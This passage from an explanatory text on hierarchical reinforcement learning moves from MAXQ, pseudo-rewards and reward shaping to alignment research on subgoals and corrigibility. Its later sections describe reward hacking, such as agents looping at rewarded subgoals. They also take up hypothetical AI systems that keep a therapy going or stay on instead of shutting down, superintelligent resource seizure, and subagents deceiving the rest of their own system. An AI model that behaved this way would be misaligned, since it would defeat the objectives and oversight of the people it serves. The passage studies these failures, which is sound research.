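| Total | 14,000 | 632 |

Without these omissions, the hierarchy needs more than four times as much memory as flat learning. With them, it needs about a fifth.

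The reductions have several causes. A driving move always gives a reward of -1, so one number replaces 500. The passenger doesn't affect Navigate, which depends only on the taxi's position and the target. Get always ends at the passenger's starting square, wherever the taxi began, so the value of completing the root task after Get depends only on the passenger's starting square and destination, with 4 possibilities for each. Put ends the whole task, so no completion value is needed after it.

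The saving after Get applies only when later rewards count in full. With discounting, a longer drive to the passenger makes the delivery reward worth less, so the taxi's starting position matters again.

Dropping variables also gets harder when part of the objective depends on them. Suppose the taxi has a fuel tank and loses 20 points if it runs out before delivering the passenger. Navigate shouldn't need to track fuel, since driving can't add any. But the penalty arrives while the taxi is driving, and a value function that ignores fuel can't predict it. Dietterich has the programmer split the reward by hand, so that the driving actions account for the penalty for each move and the root task accounts for the penalty for running out of fuel. The root can then decide when to refuel. This works only if the programmer assigns every part of the objective to a layer that can act on it.

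### The Taxi experiment

For the experiment, Dietterich made the task harder in two ways. Each driving move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. Once the taxi had picked up the passenger and moved one square away, the passenger changed destination with probability 0.3.

The second change ensured that the best policy wouldn't fit the hierarchy. When the passenger changes their mind, Navigate is already running with the old destination as its target, and the taxi has to get there before it can set out for the new one. Get has only one end state, so the problem with the two doors doesn't arise. The loss here comes from the hierarchy itself, and even the best hierarchical policy is worse than the global optimum.

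Dietterich compared flat Q-learning with three versions of MAXQ, averaging the results over 100 training runs. He tuned each method's settings separately to make the comparison fair.

| Method | Learning speed | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Flat Q-learning | About 80,000 actions to match the hierarchical optimum | Globally optimal |
| MAXQ with the full state | Slower to converge than flat Q-learning | No gain over flat learning |
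| MAXQ with irrelevant variables left out | About 40,000 actions | Hierarchically optimal |
| The same, with permission to interrupt subtasks | Faster still to the hierarchical optimum | Globally optimal |

All three MAXQ versions did better than flat learning at the start because the hierarchy rules out many pointless actions, such as trying to put down a passenger while running Navigate. But the hierarchy sped up learning overall only when the subtasks could ignore irrelevant variables. This supports Dietterich's case for recursive optimality, although the Taxi task is a favourable example. Its subtasks can ignore a great deal, and they lose nothing by doing so because there is a single end state.

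In a larger maze designed by Ron Parr, almost every part of the state mattered. MAXQ still learned about ten times faster than flat Q-learning, but it stored 52,043 values, while flat Q-learning needed fewer than 16,704. Its final policy also performed worse than one Dietterich had written by hand using knowledge of the wider task.

### Repair by pseudo-rewards

One way to repair the two-room maze is to give the doors different pseudo-rewards, such as −2 for ending at the upper door and −6 for ending at the lower door. From row 4, the upper door then scores −4 − 2 = −6 and the lower door scores −2 − 6 = −8. The robot now goes up, and the recursively optimal policy is also globally optimal.

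These numbers are the best values of the rest of the task, so the programmer has to know part of the solution before the robot starts learning. Dietterich describes an algorithm by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses, solves the task, replaces the guesses with the values it finds and repeats. This converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the task repeatedly may take as long as solving it without a hierarchy. In most of the experiments, Dietterich instead gave desired ends a pseudo-reward of 0 and all others a large penalty, such as −100.

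The values the parent uses must also exclude the pseudo-rewards. If the value passed up from Exit for the upper door were −6 and the root added its own completion value of −2, the total would be −8, which counts the last two moves twice. MAXQ therefore keeps two completion functions for each subtask. One includes the pseudo-rewards and determines the subtask's policy, and the other excludes them and provides the values the parent uses.

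Badly chosen pseudo-rewards can do more harm than having none. Suppose that stepping on the square just left of the upper door carries a large penalty L, so the best route uses the lower door. If the programmer gives the lower door a pseudo-reward of −10L, the robot will go through the upper door and incur the penalty every time. The loss has no upper limit because L can be arbitrarily large.

End conditions are easy to get wrong too. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the programmer defines the right-room subtask like the left-room one, so that it ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. On arriving through either door, the robot is one move from leaving and at least two from the goal, so it steps back into the left room, runs Exit again and loops forever. Parr's maze had a similar problem. A subtask for reaching the end of a hallway had to require that the robot come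 out at a different intersection from where it started. Otherwise the robot would learn to take one step back, the easiest way to finish.

Dietterich also suggests updating the pseudo-rewards during learning from the values that the parent task has found. If the subtask ignores some variables, each pseudo-reward has to be an average over them. Suppose the goal is in the top right corner in half the trials and in the bottom right corner in the other half. Each door is then 2 moves from the goal half the time and 6 moves the other half. Both pseudo-rewards average −4, so the robot goes back to taking the nearer door. To do better, Exit's policy would have to depend on the position of the goal, which would undo the savings from ignoring that variable.

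### Repair by interrupting a subtask

The robot can also learn with the hierarchy and then stop following it strictly. Dietterich uses the same kind of rule that let the traveller in Sutton and colleagues' example cut corners between landmarks, but applies it at every level of the hierarchy. If the values are accurate, the resulting policy is again never worse than the original. In the Taxi experiment, this rule let the taxi turn towards the new destination as soon as the passenger named it, which closed the remaining gap to the global optimum.

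The gain was smaller in Leslie Kaelbling's navigation task, in which a robot crosses a 10-by-10 grid by heading for a series of landmarks. In one case, the route via the landmarks takes 11 moves and the shortest route takes 9. Letting the robot interrupt its subtasks saved about one move per trip on average, and flat Q-learning eventually found routes about one move shorter than that.

Interrupting subtasks makes learning harder. An ordinary hierarchy needs values at the upper levels only for states where a subtask can begin or end, but a robot that may switch subtasks at any moment needs them for every state. The robot also has to let subtasks finish often enough to learn where they lead. Dietterich therefore let the taxi run for up to 500 actions without interruption at first and reduced the limit by 10 after each trial. Performance dipped as the taxi reached unfamiliar states but recovered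 quickly.

Interrupting subtasks doesn't fix the problem in the two-room maze. In the left room, the root task can only choose Exit, so a robot that interrupts Exit can only restart it with the same policy.

Another method from the same paper ignores the hierarchy when choosing a move. It looks one move ahead and picks the square from which the old policy would do best. Suppose the old policy sends the robot down from row 3. That policy needs 4 moves to reach the goal from row 2 and 8 from row 4, so the robot now goes up. From row 4 it still goes down, because the old policy needs 9 moves from row 3 and only 7 from row 5. A second round would correct row 4, but the improved policy usually no longer fits the hierarchy, so MAXQ can't represent its values for another round. The method also requires knowing the probabilities of where each move leads.

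### Repair by learning what follows a subtask

Other methods aim directly for hierarchical optimality. Parr and Russell use hierarchical abstract machines, which are partly written programs that control the robot. Some of a machine's internal states are choice states, where the programmer lists several options and the robot learns which is best. One machine can call another, as a MAXQ subtask calls its children.

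Parr and Russell's method differs in how the robot learns. It combines all the machines and the world into a single decision problem, in which a state records both the situation in the world and the point each machine has reached. The robot learns every choice from the total reward of the whole task. In the two-room maze, a choice made inside Exit would therefore take into account the distance left to travel beyond each door. In Parr's maze, the robot has no reason to step back to the previous intersection, since that brings it no closer to the goal. The method found a good policy in Parr's maze in 270,000 iterations, while flat Q-learning needed 9,000,000.

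The disadvantage, as Dietterich points out, is that Exit's choices now depend on where the goal is. In general, the robot has to learn them using the full state, and it can't reuse them in a different task.

*Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Andre and Russell, extends the machines with features of ordinary programming languages, such as parameters, memory and interrupts. They tested the extended language on a robot that had to deliver mail, patrol four places in a building, keep its battery charged and keep its camera lens clean. It could also collect occasional extra rewards at the patrolled places. The program needed 9 machines instead of the 63 required in the older language, and the robot had to learn 15,800 values instead of the 307,200 required by flat learning.

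The robot's designers had assumed that it should patrol whenever there was no mail to deliver, and the program included a routine for navigating to a given place. But late mail reduced the reward so much that the best policy was to wait in the mail room. The robot learned to stay there whenever the program called the navigation routine, whatever the destination. When Andre and Russell changed the program to prevent this, the routine worked as intended again, but the robot earned less reward.

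Ignoring its orders served the robot's top-level objective, so this is a case of negative loss in execution. But "navigate to this place" no longer described what the routine did. An engineer who relied on the name would have misjudged the robot's behavior, and another program couldn't have used the routine for navigation. With a recursively optimal policy, the name stays accurate because the subtask has its own fixed definition of success.

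In *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Andre and Russell (2002) tried to get hierarchical optimality while keeping the savings from ignoring variables. They built the partial programs into the programming language Lisp, and the result became known as ALisp. On two variants of the Taxi task, the robot learned better policies faster and could transfer skills from one problem to another.

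ALisp divides each value into three parts: the reward from the next action, the reward from then until the current subtask ends, and the reward after that. From row 4 of the two-room maze, going up scores −1 − 3 − 2 = −6 and going down scores −1 − 1 − 6 = −8. MAXQ bases Exit's policy on only the first two parts, which total −4 for going up and −2 for going down, so it favours going down.

The third part brings back some of the difficulty that MAXQ avoids. According to *A compact, hierarchical Q-function decomposition* (2012), it often depends on many variables, because almost anything in the state may affect what happens later. The paper looks for a way to get hierarchically optimal behaviour without learning the third part.

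## A three-state example of a subgoal rewarded for its own sake

One repair for the two-room maze was to give each door a pseudo-reward equal to the value of the rest of the trip. This was safe because Exit ended at the door, so the robot collected the pseudo-reward once and moved on. An agent that can stay at a subgoal and collect a reward there at every step may never move on. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a three-state example to show that even a small reward of this kind can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

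They distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want only as a means to something else. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, and an AI assistant has to work out what she likes. She could make that choice because she enjoys vegetables, or because she eats them for her health despite disliking them. The assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

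The agent in the example has only one layer. A person has the objective and passes it to the agent through a reward, from which the agent learns.

### Three states and two actions

The states form a loop, and at every step the agent chooses to move or to stay.

| State | True reward | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the subgoal with probability ε, otherwise remains | Remains |
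| Instrumental goal (the subgoal) | −1 | Reaches the terminal goal | Remains |
| Terminal goal | M | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

Each step at the subgoal gives a reward of −1, but passing through it is the only way to reach the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M. The person wants to maximize the long-run average reward per step.

Suppose M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one at the subgoal and one at the terminal goal. Each loop takes 102 steps on average and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. In general, the average reward per step is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε).

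Suppose a designer sets the reward at the subgoal to 5 instead of −1 to encourage the agent. The agent has three basic policies, and one of them is always optimal.

| Policy | True reward per step | Reward per step with 5 at the subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Go to the subgoal and stay there | −1 | 5 |

With the designer's reward, the agent goes to the subgoal and stays there. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the lowest average possible. A much smaller reward for the subgoal would have had the same effect, since staying becomes the best policy once that reward exceeds 100/101, or about 0.99.

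The specification loss is 0.97 − (−1) = 1.97 per step. All of it is loss in choosing, because the interface could have carried the true reward of −1 and the agent maximized the reward it was given.

### Mixing reward with value

A designer might pick the number 5 arbitrarily, but Marklund and colleagues focus on a more systematic error, in which the reward for a state includes some of the value of being in that state.

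Value needs a slightly different definition here because the loop never ends and the total reward grows without limit. A state's value is the sum of how far each future reward falls above or below the long-run average, assuming the agent follows the best policy. Only the differences between states matter, so the common state's value can be set to 0. The subgoal's value is then about 97.06 and the terminal goal's about 99.03. The subgoal's value is high because an agent there has skipped an average wait of 100 steps, each of which earns 0.97 less than the average.

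By reward, the subgoal is the worst of the three states. By value, it is almost the best.

A reward function r̂ conflates the true reward r with the value V* if

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V*

for some β above 0 and no greater than 1. β is the degree of conflation. The constants c, which must be positive, and k allow for a different scale or zero point, neither of which affects which policy is best. Paying 5 at the subgoal corresponds to a β of about 0.06, so the designer's reward is 94 per cent reward and 6 per cent value. The agent starts to stay at the subgoal when β is just over 0.02.

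### Why a small mixture is enough

The paper's first theorem generalises this to any minimum degree of conflation, however small. If M is large enough and ε small enough for that degree, every policy that is optimal for r̂ has a true average reward of −1.

This happens because the agent can collect the reward at the subgoal at every step, but the reward at the terminal goal only once per loop. For an agent that keeps moving, M therefore adds only about εM to the average. The subgoal is one step from the terminal goal, so its value is close to M, and mixing in a fraction β of that value adds about βM for every step spent there. Staying gives the higher average if βM exceeds εM by enough to cover the true cost of the subgoal. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, about half of the 2 per cent threshold comes from ε and the other half from that cost. As M grows, the cost matters less and the threshold falls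 towards 1 per cent.

Marklund and colleagues prove the theorem for ε below β/3 and M above 9/β². These conditions are stricter than necessary. For the designer who gave a reward of 5, they require M above about 2,400, but the agent already gets stuck at M = 100.

In the theorem, β is fixed first, and then an environment is chosen where that much conflation is disastrous. If the environment is fixed first instead, a small enough β does no harm.

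The result also requires that the agent discount later rewards only slightly. Suppose the subgoal gives a reward of 5 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. From the subgoal, staying forever is worth 50 and moving on is worth about 102, so the agent moves on. With γ = 0.99, staying is worth 500 and moving on about 203, so it stays. The agent with the lower γ does better by the true objective because it gives little weight to the long wait that follows the terminal goal.

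### Where this could happen outside the example

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment vulnerable:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

An experiment by Ibarz and colleagues in 2018 seems to fit this description. They trained agents to play Atari games with rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can complete it only once, but it can stand on the ladder indefinitely. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung.

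Similar behaviour can have a different cause. In *Private Eye*, another of the games, the agent moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding and sometimes jumped but missed. Marklund and colleagues think the agent received learned reward for almost catching the suspect, and they treat this as a separate problem.

The more serious examples are hypothetical. One is an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion for about a minute at first, then for longer and longer periods. If the AI therapist's reward includes some credit for each short period, it could keep asking for short periods forever, since a cured patient would leave and the reward would stop. In another example, a person wants an AI system to shut down, and the system earns reward for steps towards shutting down. It then has a reason to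 stay on and keep taking those steps. This differs from the usual argument that an AI system might resist shutdown because it needs to be running to achieve its other goals.

The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave a general version for future work. They expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value, but they still expect people's anticipation of future rewards to strongly influence what a system learns.

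### How learning from choices produces the mixture

The mixture can arise unintentionally. Many systems learn their reward from people who watch pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the clip they prefer. A program then looks for the reward function that best explains these choices. The usual method assumes that people compare the clips' total rewards, R_A and R_B, and choose clip A with probability σ(R_A − R_B). The function σ converts the difference into a probability, which is 0.5 when the totals are equal.

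People also think about what will happen after a clip ends. A person who cares only about winning at chess will still prefer a clip in which the opponent loses a queen. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) therefore proposes that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards plus the value of its final state.

Consider two clips that start in the same state s and last one step, with one ending in x and the other in y. If the person chooses in this way, the reward of s cancels out:

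σ([r(s) + V*(x)] − [r(s) + V*(y)]) = σ(V*(x) − V*(y))

The program assumes that the person is comparing rewards:

σ([r̂(s) + r̂(x)] − [r̂(s) + r̂(y)]) = σ(r̂(x) − r̂(y))

With unlimited data, the program matches these two probabilities by making every difference in r̂ equal to the corresponding difference in V*. If the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1).

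In the three-state example, the person needs to make only two kinds of comparison. The person almost always prefers reaching the subgoal to remaining in the common state, and prefers moving on from the subgoal to staying there about 88 per cent of the time. From these comparisons, the program infers a reward of 97.06 for the subgoal and 99.03 for the terminal goal. An agent that stays at the subgoal then receives 97.06 per step, while one that always moves receives only 1.92. The agent therefore learns to stay at the subgoal, even though the person usually preferred moving on.

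Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any ε between 0 and 1 if M is larger than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). With ε = 0.01, M only has to exceed about 1.01. This proof covers only one-step clips. Longer clips contain more of the true reward, so the program learns a mixture of reward and value instead of value alone. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment in that case too.

A natural repair is to have the program fit two functions, one for reward and one for value. Marklund and Van Roy tested this and recovered the reward efficiently, even when the choices reflected false beliefs about the environment. The method needs longer clips than the one-step comparisons above, where the reward cancels out. In longer clips, the states along the way can have different rewards, which affect the choice even if both clips start in the same state. Separating reward from value perfectly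 may also be too difficult, and the three-state example shows that a small error in the separation can be enough to cause the failure.

A learned reward can also have this flaw for other reasons. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, describe a gridworld with tomato plants in which a reward learned from preferences gave the agent credit for entering any tomato square, so the agent looped in one. They computed the preferences from the true reward of whole runs, so anticipation of what came next can't explain the error. Their method starts from a human-written reward and uses preferences to correct it, mainly by lowering the reward for steps where it is too high. It matched or beat the alternatives in all four test environments. In one, a simulation of blood glucose control, performance later got worse when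 they trained an agent on the repaired reward for much longer.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Designers can also make the mistake by hand. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. To help it learn, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

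Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal at the right end. Every move has a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which has a reward of 100. A designer adds a bonus of 3 each time the agent makes any of the three moves to the right. A move to the right that doesn't reach the goal now earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. By repeating this forever, it can earn more than it would by reaching the goal.

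The remedy is to take the bonus away when the agent goes back. Suppose the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the goal also has a potential of 9, and the agent receives the change in potential as a bonus at each move. A move to the right still earns 2, but a move back now loses 4. Going forward and back therefore loses 2, as it did before the designer added any bonuses. The direct route from the left-hand end earns 106 instead of 97, and every other route from there to the goal also earns 9 more than before.

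### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, prove that this works in general. Let Φ be a potential function, which assigns a number to every state. Whenever the agent goes from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus a bonus of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The best policy with the bonus is then also the best policy without it. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses as the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ:

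[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes. The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The terms for later states cancel in the same way, leaving only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows, so the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's value therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy and the gaps between policies stay the same.

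The three-state example uses average reward without discounting, so the bonuses over n steps add up to Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). This sum stays within a fixed bound however long the agent runs, so its contribution to the average approaches zero.

An agent that stays in state s gets a bonus of γΦ(s) − Φ(s), or −(1 − γ)Φ(s). Without discounting, this is zero. If the subgoal has a potential of 5 and the other two states have 0, the agent gains 5 when it reaches the subgoal, nothing while it stays there and −5 when it leaves. The average reward per step is therefore unchanged, at −1 for staying and 0.97 for moving. With γ = 0.99, the agent gets a bonus of 4.95 for reaching the subgoal from the common state and a penalty of 0.05 for each step it then stays there. If it stays forever, the discounted penalties add up to 4.95, which cancels the bonus for arriving.

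Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added bonus may change the best policy.

The best potential function is V*. With the values from the three-state example as potentials, every correct move earns an average immediate reward of 0.97, while staying at the subgoal earns −1 and staying in the common state earns 0, so the agent can find the best policy by looking one step ahead. The same values caused the worst possible behaviour when the agent received them as a reward for being in a state. They are harmless here because the agent receives only the change from one state to the next.

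In practice, designers have to estimate V*. Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid where the agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. They estimated the number of steps needed to go straight to the goal and raised the potential by a fifth of that number for each flag collected. This rewards progress through the subgoals without rewarding the same flag twice, but only because the state records which flags the agent already has. According to *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025), well-chosen potentials greatly speed up learning in grid tasks like these.

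### What these bonuses cannot fix

Under the theorem, adding potential-based bonuses doesn't change which policy is best for the reward the designer starts with. If that reward already gives 5 at the subgoal, the agent will stay there with or without the bonuses. The method is useful to a designer who can write down the true reward and keep hints separate from it. A reward learned from people's choices may already have value mixed into it, and removing it would require knowing how much is there.

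The guarantee also doesn't cover how quickly the agent learns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) shows that adding the bonuses has the same effect as starting the agent with different value estimates. Good estimates speed up learning, but the agent has to unlearn bad ones and may still be acting on them if training stops early.

The telescoping argument assumes that the agent receives the original reward along with the bonuses, but in a layered controller the lower layer often receives only what the upper layer sends it. If the upper layer sent only potential-based bonuses, every policy would earn the same total, whether or not it reached the subgoal. The lower layer needs either the top-level reward as well, which layering was meant to make unnecessary, or a signal for when to stop pursuing the subgoal, such as an end condition or the limits implied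 by the goal that the subgoal serves.

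## A proposal that subgoals should carry the limits of the goal they serve

People running an errand usually know what they mustn't damage along the way because they know what the errand is for. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, argue that every instrumental goal comes with such limits. If a lower layer kept to them, an upper layer could leave much of the specification unstated with little loss. The agent in the three-state example had no such limits. It treated the subgoal as an end in itself and stayed there.

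The argument is informal, and no theorem or experiment supports it. Wentworth and Lorell posted it in January 2025 on a forum about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Some of the best objections are in the readers' comments there.

### The cake and the restaurant

A baker whose only aim is to bake one chocolate cake doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. Suppose the baker has no cocoa and has to go out to buy some. If the oven melts just after the baker finds cocoa, the trip was pointless. The goal "get cocoa" doesn't mention the oven, but the baker wants cocoa only for the cake, which rules out getting it in any way that would make the other steps of baking much harder.

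In the second example, a chef cares only about the long-term success of a restaurant, and a customer orders a chocolate cake, which becomes the instrumental goal. The chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so he or she should avoid wasting ingredients or breaking tools that any likely dish might need. Other chefs share the kitchen, so after using some eggs, the chef should put the rest where the others will look for them, to save them time searching. An instrumental goal can therefore also require the chef to act predictably and keep colleagues informed.

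Many different goals require the same means, a fact known as instrumental convergence. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses it to argue that although it is hard to predict what a superintelligent AI would ultimately want, some of what it would want along the way is easier to predict. The usual worry is that such an AI would seize resources because they help with almost any goal. In the restaurant, those resources are clean plates, counter space and money. A chef who cared only about the cake might take them all, while one who cares about the restaurant leaves them for the others and may even wipe down a counter. Wentworth and Lorell stress that this cooperative behavior needs no extra rule because it follows from wanting the cake for the restaurant's sake.

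### From the kitchen to corrigibility

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction from the people responsible for it. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes the original 2014 proposal as one for AI that reliably helps rather than hinders its programmers, even while its goals are imperfect. Corrigibility is difficult to achieve because most goals give a system a reason to resist being switched off or changed.

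Wentworth and Lorell think the considerate chef behaves much like a corrigible system, because the chef stays out of other people's way and lets them see what is going on. Wentworth and Lorell like that these habits come from one idea instead of separate rules, because a single idea is more likely to produce good behaviour in situations nobody planned for.

So far the chef is considerate only towards people who serve the same restaurant, and might be willing to ruin a taxi driver in another city. Wentworth and Lorell extend the argument by supposing that plates, counter space and money are the only things that nearly every goal in the kitchen requires. A chef who protects those three will rarely obstruct anyone there, whatever their goal. An AI system that did the same for the resources that most goals in the world require would be corrigible towards people in general.

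They then ask whether such a system needs a terminal goal. It has to handle instrumental goals anyway, so its highest goal could be instrumental too. The system would pursue that goal as if the goal served some further purpose, and would stay within limits that suit almost any purpose.

Several readers wondered what this agent would be trying to achieve. One pictured goals as points, with an arrow from each goal to the goal it serves. If there are finitely many goals and every goal has an outgoing arrow, the arrows must form a loop. A video-game player who kills monsters to gain experience, and wants experience to kill more monsters, is in such a loop. Another reader thought designers would still have to specify something at the top, but perhaps much less precisely. That seems the more useful version of the idea, because the limits only restrict how an agent does a task and don't give it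 a task to do.

Wentworth and Lorell don't yet have a formal definition of an instrumental goal. They suggest taking a class of optimisation problems, splitting each into subproblems, writing out the limits each subproblem should carry, and looking for a common pattern. They also suggest training a system to work alongside many copies of itself on shared goals and seeing how it behaves.

### What a subagent would have to know

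In the cake example, the person who wants the cake also fetches the cocoa, but in a layered controller the upper layer has to pass the limits to the lower one. A complete set of limits would give the optimal value, V*(x), of every state x in which the lower layer might finish. For example, having cocoa and an oven is worth far more than having cocoa and a puddle of metal. The pseudo-rewards that fixed the two-room maze provided exactly this information, which the programmer had to work out in advance.

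A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's post described two less demanding ways to protect the parent goal. The first is to check each action against the parent goal before taking it. This requires access to that goal, and it becomes much harder when many subagents act at once, since actions that are harmless separately may do damage together. Ten subagents with five possible actions each have almost ten million combinations of actions. The second is to restrict each subagent to the kinds of action that seldom cause trouble, such as local and reversible ones, and let it ignore the parent goal. One of the authors confirmed that they had the second in mind.

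Prices can also pass on information about other subgoals, as a second reader suggested. Suppose a kitchen has six eggs. A cake made with four eggs earns 20, and one made with two earns 17. Two customers are waiting for omelettes, and each omelette uses two eggs and earns 5. A cake chef who ignores the omelettes uses four eggs, and the kitchen earns 20 + 5 = 25. Now suppose the kitchen charges its chefs 2 for each egg. The larger cake is worth 20 − 8 = 12 to its chef and the smaller one 17 − 4 = 13, so a chef who knows only the price of an egg, and nothing about the omelettes, uses two eggs. That leaves enough for both omelettes, and the kitchen earns 17 + 10 = 27.

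However, someone has to set the right price. The reader imagined a single AI system that understands the whole situation and uses prices only to simplify its calculations. A third reader pointed out that suitable prices may not exist when one person's demand depends on another's. If a rich buyer wants a handbag only while nobody else has it, and a poorer buyer wants it only while the rich one does, no price produces a stable outcome. Some harms are also hard to price, such as damage to an AI system's reputation in a society that reacts unpredictably.

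When a subagent can't learn about the other subgoals, it has to rely on limits that suit most goals. Such limits would protect the oven, which almost any baker needs, but wouldn't help the robot in the two-room maze, where the better door depends on where the goal is. General limits can prevent widespread damage, though they can't replace all the information that an interface leaves out.

Even an agent that knows its parent goal can get the limits wrong. The programmers of Mars Polar Lander surely knew that its engines had to keep running until it landed, but they didn't know that its leg sensors could falsely signal touchdown when the legs deployed.

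Limits can also be too strict. One reader gave the example of a head chef who closes the restaurant for renovation, which stops the other chefs from working for a while but serves the restaurant in the long run. Another argued that constraints are usually either easy to get around or so tight that they paralyse the agent. A corrigible agent would avoid the paralysis by asking the person it works for whenever an action seemed unusually hard to undo, but the agent that Wentworth and Lorell describe may not have anyone to ask. One of the two replied elsewhere in the discussion that they didn't expect hard constraints and had used them only to illustrate the idea. In the version with prices, the agent would instead respect something like property rights, divided up in a way that suits many different goals.

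### When the parent goal is bad

Limits taken from a parent goal can reduce specification loss, but they can't correct the parent goal itself. Suppose the restaurant is a front for laundering money, and the chefs share that aim. They will keep the false accounts in order, leave each other the supplies they need and pass on warnings promptly. The limits will work as intended, and the crime will go more smoothly because of them.

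Corrigibility matters most when someone outside the system wants to stop it or change its aims. Wentworth and Lorell's most detailed critic accepted that parts of an agent should tend to be corrigible towards the whole, because no agent wants a limb that defies it. The harder problem is to build an AI system that stays corrigible to its supervisors after it has become far more powerful than they are. The critic also noticed that the restaurant in the story has no owner, although someone has to direct the chefs.

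Wentworth and Lorell defend the proposal by arguing that the limits would be much the same for any goal, so a bad top-level goal would matter less. The critic predicted that an agent with only convergent goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and saw no reason for it to respect anyone else's aims. One of the authors replied that the agent would do this only where doing so didn't interfere with other subgoals across a wide range of terminal goals. In this author's view, the agent might still build on a large scale, but it would make the results easy for others to use.

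This answer depends on which goals are included. One reader recalled a friend playing loud dance music in the woods one night. The rest of the group saw no harm, since there were no other people for hundreds of metres, but the reader worried about the squirrels and pigeons. Another reader observed that a chef's limits do little to keep a kitchen liveable for cockroaches. Somebody has to decide whose goals count, and that decision largely functions as a terminal goal.

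The argument also assumes that the agents aren't enemies. In a war or a police operation, each side wants to make the other's subgoals harder, and benefits from being unpredictable and grabbing resources early. According to a further comment, the reasoning also fails once one agent becomes powerful enough to ignore everyone else. This is a serious problem for extending the argument to strangers, whose goals a dominant agent might not need, but it doesn't affect the original restaurant example, where the chef is considerate because the others are useful to a shared goal.

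Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, groups the proposal with methods that limit an AI system's impact on the world, and argues that such methods can't distinguish good advice from manipulation because both change what a person is trying to do. Even a true fact can have large effects, so a limit strict enough to stop an AI system from manipulating people might also stop it from telling them anything important.

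### Parts that work against the whole

Wentworth and Lorell's limits are one possible answer to what Demski and Garrabrant (2018) call subsystem alignment, the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against each other. Demski and Garrabrant start with a deliberately crude design in which one part is meant to form accurate beliefs and another uses those beliefs to track its own success. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, deceiving the first may be easier than succeeding. They conclude that a design shouldn't depend on its parts being equally powerful.

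Their example of a subgoal is a staircase. An agent that builds houses shouldn't create a subagent that cares only about stairs, since the best possible staircase might leave no room for a kitchen. They want the subgoal to "point back" to the main goal, so that the subagent cares about stairs only as part of a house. But if the subagent carries the whole goal of building a house, its task is no simpler than the original agent's. The agent needs to pass down more than the goal of building stairs but less than the whole goal, and adding limits to the subgoal might be a way to do that.

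A subagent may also aim to look successful. Demski and Garrabrant ask how to tell a subsystem, without giving it the whole goal, to do a job rather than convince the rest of the system that it is doing it. Limits that require a subagent to be open about its work would help only if it couldn't falsify its reports.

They think the problem may be manageable for parts that people design and for subgoals that an AI system sets explicitly, if people learn to delegate reliably. One precaution is to give the parts no goals. For example, the house-builder could search through staircase designs without creating an agent that has its own goal of building stairs. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah questioned its apparent assumption that subagents have long-term goals. A subagent that has only ten minutes and a drawing program has little opportunity to take control of the wider project.

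Mesa-optimisation is a separate problem. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for cases where a trained model is itself an optimiser and may pursue a goal of its own. That goal emerges from training, whereas an upper layer sets a subgoal and passes it down.

### Whether a subagent's corrigibility is easier to specify

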